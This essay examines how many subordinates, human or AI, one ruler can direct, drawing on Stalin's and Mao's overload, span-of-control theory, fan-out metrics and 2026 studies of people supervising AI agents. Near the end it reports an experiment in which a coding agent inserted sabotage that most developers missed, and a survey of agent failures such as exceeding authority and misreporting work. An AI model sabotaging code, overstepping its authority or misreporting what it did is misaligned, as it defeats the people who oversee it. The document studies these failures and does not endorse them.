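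From the autumn of 1960, after those changes had ended in disaster, Mao delegated again and withdrew to what the party called the "second front". Colleagues led by Liu Shaoqi ran daily affairs on the "first front". Mao could still overrule them at any time. He often disliked what they were doing but only occasionally told them so. In 1966 he turned on Liu and removed him.

Mao's retreat did not make it safe for others to decide. Teiwes describes how Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had removed during the Cultural Revolution, wrote in August 1972 to ask for work. Mao commented favourably on the letter, but a Politburo meeting called by Zhou reached no conclusion, and Zhou did not press the matter. Four months later, Zhou asked two other officials to think of a post for Deng. They suggested vice premier, but Zhou dealt with a different official's case first because he needed Mao's views on Deng's. Zhou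 finally asked Mao, who quickly agreed.

This decision took months, though Mao spent very little time on it. His subordinates thought they knew what he wanted but would not act until they were certain, so the delay did not come from the shortage of time that limits chief executives. An AI agent that predicted Mao's wishes as well as Zhou did, and had nothing to fear from a wrong guess, might have settled the matter in August. But it would also have acted on its wrong guesses, and Mao would have had to accept the results.

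### False reports in the Great Leap Forward

The worst failure involved the information Mao received from his subordinates. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise farm and factory output faster than any country ever had. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took its share of the grain based on these reports. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people.

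Teiwes describes systematic efforts at successive levels to stop accurate reports of the devastation from moving up the chain of command. Leaders in Beijing still heard fairly early about food shortages and cases of starvation, but they treated these as temporary and isolated and did not seriously follow up. When more dramatic evidence arrived in early 1960, Zhou called for an investigation, suggested that the reports might be exaggerated, and apparently did not pass them to Mao. Mao did not take decisive action until that autumn.

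Officials had good reason to keep quiet. In the summer of 1959, at a party conference in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap. Mao took this as a personal attack. Peng lost his post, and policies that Mao had begun to moderate became more extreme again.

Fear was only part of the cause. In 1955, before the Leap, Mao set relatively restrained targets for merging peasants' farms into cooperatives, and lower officials eager to please him went much faster. Conditions during the Leap also varied greatly from place to place under the same national leadership. Teiwes notes that some counties with huge numbers of deaths lay next to counties with very few, and that three provinces with radical leaders accounted for around 58% of all famine deaths. Some local leaders evidently protected people better than others.

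An AI agent with no post to lose would have less reason to hide a bad harvest, though it might still be eager to please if its developer had trained it that way. Honest reports would also have helped only as far as Mao was willing to act on them. By late 1958 he knew of some of the Leap's excesses and had begun to correct them, but he was so committed to the campaign that nobody could question its basic premises.

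### How much of the load came from fear

The timing of Stalin's overload suggests that frightened officials did not cause most of it, so a ruler with fearless AI agents could still face much the same problem. In Wheatcroft's figures, Politburo decisions doubled from 1,858 in 1928 to 3,878 in 1931, as the state took over farming and began to plan industry from the centre. This increase came before 1932, when Gregory and Harrison think Stalin's personal rule became unchallenged, and well before the Great Terror. The number of decisions did not jump during the Terror, with 3,425 in 1937 and 2,185 in 1938.

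This evidence is only suggestive, because the Politburo's agenda is not a count of the questions people sent to Stalin. Officials also had reasons to be careful before the Terror, such as the purge of Gosplan's specialists around 1930. But the figures fit the view that the load grew mainly because the state had taken on more decisions.

Scholars disagree about how frightened Stalin's colleagues were. Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, uses both men to challenge the usual picture of dictators who rule by whim while their colleagues live in constant fear. Wheatcroft points out that after Stalin died, his surviving colleagues had a motive to spread that picture, since it relieved them of responsibility for what they had done together. He cites Boris Bazhanov, a secretary of Stalin's who defected in 1928 and recalled that Stalin would let everyone else speak and then propose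 what most of them already favoured. Bazhanov was describing the 1920s, however, and Wheatcroft agrees that Stalin became much more tyrannical in his last years.

Part of the load on Stalin came from rivalry between departments. Gregory and Harrison found that after 1930 the Politburo agreed on general strategy, but its members divided according to the departments they ran. Kaganovich defended the wider interest while he oversaw transport for the party, but as soon as he became transport minister, he began demanding more rails and investment. His loyalties were the same, so the job seems to have changed his position. AI agents might not want bigger departments for their own sake, but an agent ordered to make the trains run would still have reason to ask for rails.

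Stalin also added to his workload by attacking decisions he had left to others. In September 1933 he told his colleagues to decide for themselves, and within weeks he attacked them over the tractors. A frightened official would conclude that it was safer to ask next time. A perfectly loyal AI agent trying to learn what Stalin wanted would probably conclude the same, because he had just shown that he cared about tractors. Stalin refused to provide a general rule, and neither the official nor the agent could easily have worked one out from his behaviour.

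The rest of the workload came from the economy he had chosen to build. In a market economy, buyers and sellers decide where most of the potatoes, timber and trucks go, and prices help them judge what is scarce. Soviet leaders made those choices themselves, and Gregory argues that without prices to guide them, they found it hard to tell important decisions from trivial ones. A dictator who left most of the economy to markets would have far fewer decisions to make, with or without AI.

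AI could do much of the calculation that a planned economy needs. Software could now quickly draw up a schedule for shipping grain from 34 regions, which was hard work in 1931. But someone would still have to decide which regions would not get enough. In 1931 and 1932 Stalin worried about hunger in his native Georgia and angrily ordered a minister to send grain there, while in other regions he treated "feigning hunger" as a crime against the revolution. An AI staff could have carried out that policy only if Stalin had told it to feed Georgians before other people, or if it had inferred that he wanted this.

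## How many subordinates, human or AI, one person can direct

Stalin eventually made his most important decisions with groups of five or six people. Soldiers and management writers had already concluded, mostly from experience, that one person can direct about that many subordinates. Later research found much wider spans of control in some kinds of work. For AI agents, the number depends on how long an agent can work unattended and how much of a person's time it needs afterwards.

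### Hamilton, Urwick and Graicunas

The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that an average brain finds its "effective scope in handling from three to six other brains". He reasoned that a chief who delegates freely to two heads of branches won't have enough to do, because they will seldom need to consult him. Three will keep him fairly busy, and six will give him a ten-hour day. As a warning, Hamilton described a politician who took over munitions and gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself. The politician nearly died of overwork and delayed everyone else's work. Hamilton added that one person can direct more subordinates if each has less responsibility, so groups should be close to three near the top of an organization and close to six near the bottom.

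The British management writer Lyndall Urwick made this soldier's rule a principle of administration. According to *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003), in 1956 he still gave six as the best number of subordinates.

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to explain why the number should be so small in an argument published in Gulick and Urwick's collection *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). He argued that a supervisor has to keep track of more than his dealings with each subordinate. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted as two more because Dick behaves differently when Harry is there, and Harry when Dick is. Tom must also keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, because they will have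 to work together in his absence. That makes six relationships with only two subordinates.

A person directing n subordinates has n one-to-one relationships with them, and the subordinates have n(n − 1) with each other. Each subordinate can also appear in 2^(n−1) − 1 different groups with colleagues, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1) more. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | One to one | Between subordinates | In groups | Total |
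|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Graicunas counted the relationships a supervisor has to deal with, including those among the subordinates themselves. Adding a fifth subordinate to a group of four increases the workforce by a quarter but raises the number of relationships from 44 to 100. He concluded that, except in routine work, nobody should supervise more than five people, and probably only four.

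Graicunas counted every possible combination of subordinates, whether or not those people ever meet, and gave each the same weight. Twelve subordinates can form 4,083 different groups of two or more. The chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study held about 37 meetings a week, and at that rate, meeting every group once would take more than two years. No executive meets with all of these groups, and most of them have no reason to exist.

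The total also depends on how one counts. Graicunas gave a second version that counts each pair and each group only once, which yields 41 relationships for five subordinates, 78 for six and 4,161 for twelve. Neither version sets a limit by itself, and to get one he assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 in groups. Those are the figures for four subordinates, so his conclusion largely repeats his assumption.

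The more useful part of his argument concerns subordinates whose work overlaps. He allowed much wider spans when their work did not overlap. The commander of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. A head office can direct many scattered branches for the same reason.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. If a thousand agents each translate a separate document, their supervisor has only a thousand relationships to manage. If all thousand draft parts of one national budget, there are also 499,500 pairs of agents that might conflict, even ignoring larger groups. Copies of one model may be less affected by one another's presence than Dick and Harry were, but one agent can still allocate money that another agent's draft depends on.

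### Simon's objection

Simon (1946) attacked the idea that a narrow span of control makes administration efficient. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, he argued that administrative principles have the same defect as proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Anyone can find one to justify a decision already made, but they don't help in making it. Advice to keep the span narrow conflicts with equally plausible advice to minimize the number of levels a matter passes through before anyone acts on it. An organization of a given size can't do both, because fewer subordinates per supervisor means more levels.

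Simon illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who spends too much time on details such as clinic treatments, so the proposal is to put a medical officer in charge of the clinics and appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, the department already has a chief inspector and a head nurse, and the proposal is to abolish both posts because they add delay and needless review. Nine people would then report to the health officer, whose secretary would handle the work schedules. Both proposals sound sensible, and the principle of a narrow span gives no way to choose between them.

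Simon accepted that a supervisor with too many subordinates loses some control over them, but complained that nobody had worked out the best number. Writers had suggested three, five and even eleven without explaining why. This is slightly unfair to Graicunas, who did offer an explanation, though a poor one. According to nickols.us, the consultant Fred Nickols's website, Urwick said that managers should weigh the savings from a flatter organization against the confusion and indecision that come with too broad a span. He judged, without measuring, that the confusion often outweighed the savings.

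### What the best span depends on

The sociologist Joan Woodward measured spans of control in a study of more than 200 British industrial firms. Meier and Bohte report that the median chief executive in her study had six direct subordinates, though some had twelve. First-line supervisors in mass production had 50 on average, and some had 90. Hamilton's number fits the top of a firm fairly well but is far too low for a factory floor. Woodward also found that successful firms using the same kind of production had similar spans, so the technology seemed to matter more than any general rule.

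Luther Gulick, Urwick's co-editor, had suggested in 1937 that the span should depend on how varied the subordinates' work is, how stable the organization is, and how far apart people work. Meier and Bohte tested these ideas with four years of data from 678 Texas school districts. On average, there were 13.8 teachers per administrator, with districts ranging from 3 to about 30. Higher up, there were 2.4 school-level administrators per central-office administrator. These staff ratios don't show exactly who reports to whom. Meier and Bohte concluded that all three of Gulick's factors mattered, but in different ways at different levels of the hierarchy.

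By Gulick's standards, AI agents should be easy to supervise in large numbers. A developer can give every copy the same training, supervisors don't have to train replacements because copies don't resign, and distance hardly matters. The variety of the work is harder to remove, because a ruler's direct subordinates would still handle matters as different as courts, harvests and missiles, even if they all ran on the same model.

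The best span also depends on an organization's goals. Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty (2005), in *The Many Faces of Span of Control*, analysed nearly 600 public bureaucracies and found some evidence that a structure that improves performance on one goal can worsen it on another. So a ruler who wants both rapid growth and close political control might find no span that suits both.

Urgency also affects the best span, though economists disagree about the direction of the effect. Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, looked for the structure with the lowest total cost, counting both wages and decision delays. The best spans were wider towards the bottom of the hierarchy. As speed became more important relative to wages, the difference between levels shrank, and if wages did not matter, the best span was the same at every level. They noted that armies,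 which care less about cost than businesses do, tend to have more uniform spans.

In their model, greater urgency always leads to narrower spans and more levels, but Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, found that it can also make the best hierarchy wider and flatter. His managers spend time preventing subordinates from duplicating each other's work, and his workers get faster as their tasks get narrower. Urgency favors the flatter hierarchy when specialization helps enough. His example is General Electric's chief executive Jeffrey Immelt, who in 2002 had the leaders of four financial businesses deal directly with him to speed up decisions.

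AI supervisors might be so cheap that a ruler could build a hierarchy for speed alone, as Keren and Levhari think armies nearly do. The ruler would still be the only human in it, so the best span for the AI supervisors would be a poor guide to the best span for the ruler. Loyalty would not remove the need for coordination either. In Patacconi's model, managers have to spend time coordinating their subordinates even though everyone wants what the organization wants. However, he simply assumes an upper limit on how many subordinates a manager can supervise.

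Managers in the United States are directing more people. Gallup found that the average manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025 (Harter, *Span of Control*). A few very large teams pulled up the average, and the median was only five or six. About two-thirds of managers had fewer than ten reports, and 13% had 25 or more. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's new applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager, and attributes the wider trend partly to AI. But Gallup's average rose by nearly 50% between 2013 and 2025, and most of that increase came before 2025, so AI agents probably explain little of it.

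Managers of people also have to keep them motivated. Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team. Harter says that 15 to 30 minutes is enough for such a conversation. For a team of 50, that takes 12.5 to 25 hours a week. AI agents don't need encouragement, so somebody directing them could use those hours to check their work or direct more of them.

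### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots have a more exact way to think about the number. They call it fan-out, the number of robots or AI agents one operator can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich preferred the term "interaction effort", since most of it is thinking and an observer can't easily time it. The formula is

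fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can direct ten such agents. If the agent improves enough to work alone for eight hours and still needs only three minutes, the number rises to 161. But the longer run probably leaves more to review, and if the review takes 30 minutes, one operator can direct only 17.

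| Minutes working alone | Minutes of attention | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 10 |
| 480 | 3 | 161 |
| 480 | 30 | 17 |
| 480 | 53 | 10 |

In the last row, review time has grown in proportion to the length of the run, so the fan-out has not increased. Greater autonomy therefore lets one person direct more agents only if each hour of an agent's work needs less attention than before.

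Even these numbers are upper limits, because the formula ignores waiting. Suppose ten agents each need three minutes of an operator's attention in every thirty. The operator can attend to all of them without delay only if no two need attention at once, and if three stop at the same time, two have to wait.

Adding robots can also increase the attention each one needs. Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Software can choose the robot, but it may choose badly. If it takes each robot in turn, the operator may be looking at the wrong one when something happens. If it picks the robot that has made the least progress, it may keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel that nobody can fix.

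Software can't do the understanding for the operator in the same way. An operator who switches from one robot to another has to work out where the second one is, what it is doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They also found that operators who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. A suspicious ruler would therefore have a smaller span than a trusting one with the same agents.

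Making agents more capable can take up more of the operator's time if it makes them harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself for long periods but accepts orders only in formal logic. Writing those orders could take so long that using a simpler robot would be quicker. A ruler could face a milder version of this problem when writing instructions long and careful enough for an agent to follow for a year.

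A ruler with 21 seconds a year for each of a million agents could spend three minutes on each one only about once every eight and a half years.

### One commander and a hundred robots

One way round this limit is to give orders to groups. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground vehicles into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied their team's two swarm commanders, who worked in separate shifts, at the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander saw the town as a tabletop model in a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and classed it as overload in 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates.

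The commanders chose tactics, such as surveying a building, rather than directing a hundred robots individually. A computer called the dispatcher could pick suitable robots nearby and translate the order into instructions for each. The robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. One example of the display shows six groups of robots starting a mission. That is only an illustration, but it suggests that the commander's span, counted in groups, may have been close to Hamilton's.

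The team also did a lot of the work before the robots moved. It wrote mission plans and tested them in simulation, so during the exercise a commander could start a whole phase with one order. This suited a mission whose goal and terrain the team knew beforehand, but a government can rehearse fewer of its problems.

Other people helped too. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles. The swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan but did not command the robots directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, a health engineer looked after the swarm, and a field operations officer and support staff worked on the ground. The result of Adams and colleagues is good evidence that one trained person can give the orders for a hundred robots on a planned mission, but weaker evidence that one person can replace the staff around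 the commander. It also may not apply to other operators, because it comes from only two commanders, both from the team that built the system.

The number a person can follow also depends on how many they were following just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than when they had just watched a swarm of the same size.

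A sudden crisis could put a ruler in a similar position, with many more agents needing attention than a few minutes earlier. But spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising an agent's work. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, while operators assigned tasks and dealt with new problems. They also say, citing earlier research, that no single swarm size is manageable in every task.

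### People directing AI agents

The most direct evidence on how many AI agents one person can direct comes from software developers, who have begun to run several at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly did this. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time. Each participant's maximum was between three and eight, except for one developer who used a cloud service to give small, separate problems to 20 sessions. This exception fits Graicunas's rule that one person can supervise more subordinates if their work doesn't overlap.

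One developer running five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the fan-out formula in reverse to estimate how much attention each robot needed. By the same method, if five or six sessions fill a person's time, each works alone for only four or five times as long as it needs attention. This is a rough guess from one person's description, but it is far below the ratio of 160 to one that a fan-out of 161 requires.

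The developers interviewed had to spend time splitting the work so that agents did not make conflicting edits, and deciding which tasks had to wait for others. They also missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which session was doing what. Their span was close to Hamilton's, although their subordinates had no careers, moods or rivalries to manage. The sample was small and half of it was doctoral interns, so the typical number elsewhere could differ.

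Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool to reduce this load. It helps the developer plan the dependencies between tasks, keeps a log of each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also said they switched between contexts less and found it easier to keep track.

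However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but the pattern fits Olsen and Goodrich's four steps. A better screen shows which agent needs help and helps the developer remember what it was doing, but the developer still has to judge whether the work is right and decide what to do next.

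Judging even one agent's work is hard. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it. Because these developers were not checking the work, their interaction time was short and their apparent fan-out was large. The formula gives the same fan-out whether three minutes is the time an operator needs to review an agent's work or just the time they spend on it.

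Directing an agent also takes work before the final review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight of coding agents starts when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continues through repeated checks. All of that belongs in the interaction time, so a calculation that includes only the final review will overestimate how many agents one person can direct.

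Supervisors may be least likely to catch serious mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to identify 23 ways agents fail their users, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done. They then showed examples to 73 experienced users. These users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. Those who had already experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not.

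These are opinions about how noticeable the failures are, and nobody tested whether users would have caught them. If the opinions are right, a supervisor who takes on more agents by checking each one less will start to miss the worst failures first. One of the most common failures users encountered was an agent that kept running without making progress. Such an agent would count towards a ruler's span of control while doing nothing useful.

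### The number nobody has measured

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation* for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. They think span of control matters because it affects how much oversight people and AI systems have to provide and how many orchestrators a system needs, meaning agents that divide a task and assign the parts to other agents. They call it crucial to find out how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

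They give no number for how many agents one person can direct, and they report no experiment that would supply one. They say the number should depend on factors including the goal, the field, the abilities of everyone involved, and how much reliability is worth compared with cost. Critical tasks may need closer and more expensive control, while routine ones can do with less. Research on human organizations found something similar, and this answer has the weakness Simon complained of, since no one can use it to decide whether to give a person five agents or fifty.

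Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result, which is more helpful for estimating fan-out. A computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, but open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or a lot of human labour. In the earlier calculation, a task with automatic checking might still need about three minutes of attention after an eight-hour run, which gives a fan-out of 161. If someone has to review the task in detail, the fan-out would be closer to 17, or even 10. A ruler could quickly confirm that an agent had balanced the accounts, but would need much longer to judge whether it had treated a restless province wisely.

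Researchers could measure the number DeepMind asks for by planting known errors in agents' work, varying how many agents each person oversees, and counting the errors people miss over a full working day. The 2026 experiments only partly do this. Long and colleagues ran short sessions in which they counted finished tasks and asked developers how much control they felt they had. Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of drones changed, but each clip lasted only seven seconds.

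## Passing only the hard cases upward

A supervisor can direct more agents if they interrupt only when they get stuck. Alfred Sloan, who headed General Motors, described working this way in 1924. He wrote of routine details, "They never get up to us. I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes him as an example of management by exception, in which subordinates pass upward only the cases they cannot settle or are not allowed to. If AI agents could settle nearly everything themselves, a ruler might direct a great many of them this way.

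### Garicano's model

The economist Luis Garicano built the standard model of such organizations. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), he showed that a hierarchy makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Workers learn to solve the most common and easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, explain that this saves the expert's time. An expert's knowledge can solve any number of problems, but the expert has limited hours in which to use it.

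In the two-layer version that Ide and Talamàs use, each worker takes on one problem per period. Each question a worker passes up costs the supervisor a fraction h of a period, whether or not the supervisor knows the answer. A supervisor with no time to spare therefore has a span of

span = 1 / (h × share of cases unsolved)

Suppose a period is an eight-hour day and h is 0.05. A question then takes 24 minutes, and the supervisor can answer 20 a day. If subordinates solve 80% of their cases, it takes 100 of them to produce 20 questions, so the span is 100. If they solve 98%, the span rises to 1,000. Because the span depends on how often subordinates fail, a small improvement in already good subordinates increases it a lot.

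AI agents may also work much faster than people. If each of those agents handles 100 cases a day instead of one, it sends up two questions a day, and the span falls from 1,000 to 10.

| Share of cases solved | Cases per agent per day | Questions per agent per day | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 98% | 1 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 98% | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 99.98% | 100 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

The ten fast agents together still handle 1,000 cases a day, as many as the thousand slow ones did. But a ruler who used a thousand fast agents would receive 2,000 questions a day and could answer only 20. The ruler could keep up only if the agents failed on no more than one case in 5,000, instead of one in 50.

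The attention bottleneck can come back after AI has relieved it. The clearest argument for this is that the number of cases can grow while the leader's time stays fixed. A leader who spent every working hour on ten-minute decisions could make about 18,750 a year. If the government handled a million cases a year, its agents could refer nearly 2% of them to the leader. If it handled a billion, they could refer only about one in 53,000.

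The argument depends on the number of cases growing faster than the agents improve. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives a reason to expect growth. Businesses will keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again, as long as turning a messy need into a clear task costs less than the AI's work on it is worth. A ruler faces no competitive pressure to do the same and could leave cheap agents idle. But a government that could afford to inspect every farm might well decide to. The number of decisions Soviet leaders made doubled in three years when their state took on more of the economy.

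*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) derives a similar limit in a different way. In its model, AI tools reduce the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up, but may leave a minimum, f, that no tool can remove. The span can never exceed 1/f unless f is zero, in which case it has no limit. A minimum of 0.1% of a chief executive's year, or about three hours, would limit the span to 1,000 however good the tools became.

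*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is more optimistic about size, suggesting that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing without bound are intrinsic to humans and need not apply to AI. That may be true of an organization made up entirely of AI agents, but one that passes its exceptions to a human ruler is still limited by how much that person can handle.

### Who ends up answering the questions

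Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to Garicano's model as workers or supervisors that all have the same fixed level of knowledge. They assumed that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and people move towards handling exceptions. If it knows as much as a supervisor, it starts answering questions itself, and the least knowledgeable supervisors go back to routine work. In both cases, nobody who knows less than the AI answers questions.

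When there is more computing power than work to do, Garicano writes, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, while those who know more still handle the problems it can't solve. Their number shrinks as the AI improves. He adds that this applies only if a person doesn't have to be involved in every case. Some AI models beat radiologists on benchmarks as early as 2017, but radiologists are in record demand because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in each one.

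These models allocate jobs by knowledge, but a ruler holds his post for other reasons. If an AI knew more about drainage than he did, then under these models, the ruler would get no drainage questions. He would get only the questions he knows more about than the AI, mostly questions about what he wants.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, adding AI supervisors between the ruler and the agents to answer the rest achieves nothing if both layers run on the same AI, because a supervisor that knows exactly what its subordinates know can't solve any case they couldn't. A stronger model in the upper layer would help, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a test in which a small coding model could pass tasks to one with over four times as many parameters. Tasks that were hard for the small model were often hard for the large one too, so the gains were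 well below what they would have been if the large model had solved every task passed to it. The test used a single pair of fairly weak models, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

People also receive cases they can't solve. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs allow humans and machines to be good at different things. In one of their numerical examples, the AI fails on 60% of problems and the human can solve only a third of those, so two-thirds of the questions waste the human's time. A better AI could solve some of the problems the human can't, which would leave the human with fewer questions and a larger share that they can answer. A ruler would benefit in the same way. But Ide and Talamàs ignore waiting times, as the fan-out formula does, so their spans are also upper limits.

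Models differ on whether AI will widen spans soon. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that AI makes confident mistakes that people have to check for, and find that the span of control first narrows as AI improves and only later widens. They advise firms not to remove layers early, since this could create a bottleneck just when expert oversight matters more. However, they define span as the number of human workers per human expert, which can narrow simply because AI has replaced some of the workers, without making the experts any busier. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models how the relative costs of people and AI affect the number of layers, likewise cautions that its results don't mean every organization will become flatter.

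### Knowing that a case is hard

In Garicano's model, workers try to solve each problem and pass up only those they fail to solve. The dictator's curse led Stalin's officials to refer even trivial matters upward, and the model leaves out such motives. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, noted that economists had yet to combine theories of costly information processing with theories of incentives. AI agents without careers to protect might fit Garicano's model better than people do, provided they can tell when they have failed.

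In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task, for example by asking for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated human, which gave the missing information only if they asked about the right thing. Most of the gaps became apparent only after an agent started work.

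With full information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. These figures understate the models' ability to notice missing information, because a model had to fill every gap to pass a task. On the database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. The worst, GPT-5.3-Codex, found 14%. No model found more than half of the gaps in the programming tasks.

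Suppose a government has 1,000 cases a day, of which 20 need the ruler's decision, and its agents do as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with databases. They would bring him about 12 of the 20, along with about ten unnecessary questions. Handling these would take slightly more than his whole day, and the agents would settle the other eight cases by guessing. If the agents never asked him anything, his span of control would appear unlimited.

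Better training should reduce this problem. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved at both asking questions and solving the tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model had learned something general about recognizing what it could not work out. Newer models may already do much better than those of early 2026.

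A ruler also has to decide how readily agents should ask for guidance. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a balance between the burden of interrupting a supervisor and the risk of letting an agent act alone, particularly when its mistakes can't be undone. The ruler can always reduce interruptions by letting agents guess more often.

### Cases that are hard because nobody knows the ruler's wish

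Trinh and colleagues required every gap in their benchmark to have a single correct answer, which they stored in advance. Garicano's model similarly assumes that a problem has a solution and that someone further up may know it. Many political questions have no such answer. When 34 Soviet regions lobbied over their shares of the grain, the dispute went up to someone with the authority to decide who would go short, not to someone who knew more about farming.

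Such questions may also take longer to answer. The model holds h fixed, but if AI settles all the easy cases, the rest will probably need more thought. Suppose agents improve from solving 80% of cases to 98%, while the average time needed to answer a question they pass upward rises from 24 minutes to four hours. The span would still be 100, because there would be a tenth as many questions but each would take ten times as long.

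A serious objection to the argument from growing volume is that AI can learn from the ruler's past answers. Copies of an AI model could all consult the same record, so the ruler would have to settle each kind of question only once, and a hundredfold increase in cases might bring hardly any new questions. Much of what a government does is repetitive, and once a ruler has decided one case of late tax payment, agents may be able to settle the next million.

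Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice for several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a piece of information, such as an unstated preference, can search past records or ask. It doesn't know whether the answer is on record, and each failed search makes it less likely that it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is on record, and each search finds a recorded answer half the time. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but after three failures the next has less than 6%. If nobody recorded the preference, the agent can learn it only by asking.

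Wang and colleagues also devised a method for deciding when each agent should ask and which question the person should answer first. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The best order depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't work it out separately, and a scheduler with access to the whole queue has to choose what reaches the ruler next. Good scheduling can make better use of a ruler's attention, but he still has to answer the questions. It can even lead to more of them, because an agent with other work may do better to ask early and continue that work while it waits.

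In this model, any answer an agent finds on record is correct. A ruler's old decisions are less dependable. In 1958, Mao took control of the economy back from Zhou Enlai. An agent that had learned from Mao's earlier decisions would have found plenty of precedent for sending economic questions to Zhou, and would have kept doing so.

A record of a ruler's answers is also hard to apply to new situations if it contains what he decided but not which facts would have changed his mind. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) argues that organizations often give AI the normal rule without telling it where the rule stops working. Experienced staff learn this from practice and from one another. Copier technicians, for instance, told "war stories" about odd breakdowns that the official documentation left out. The ruler could explain his reasons each time, which would make each question take longer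 but would be worthwhile if it prevented enough later ones.

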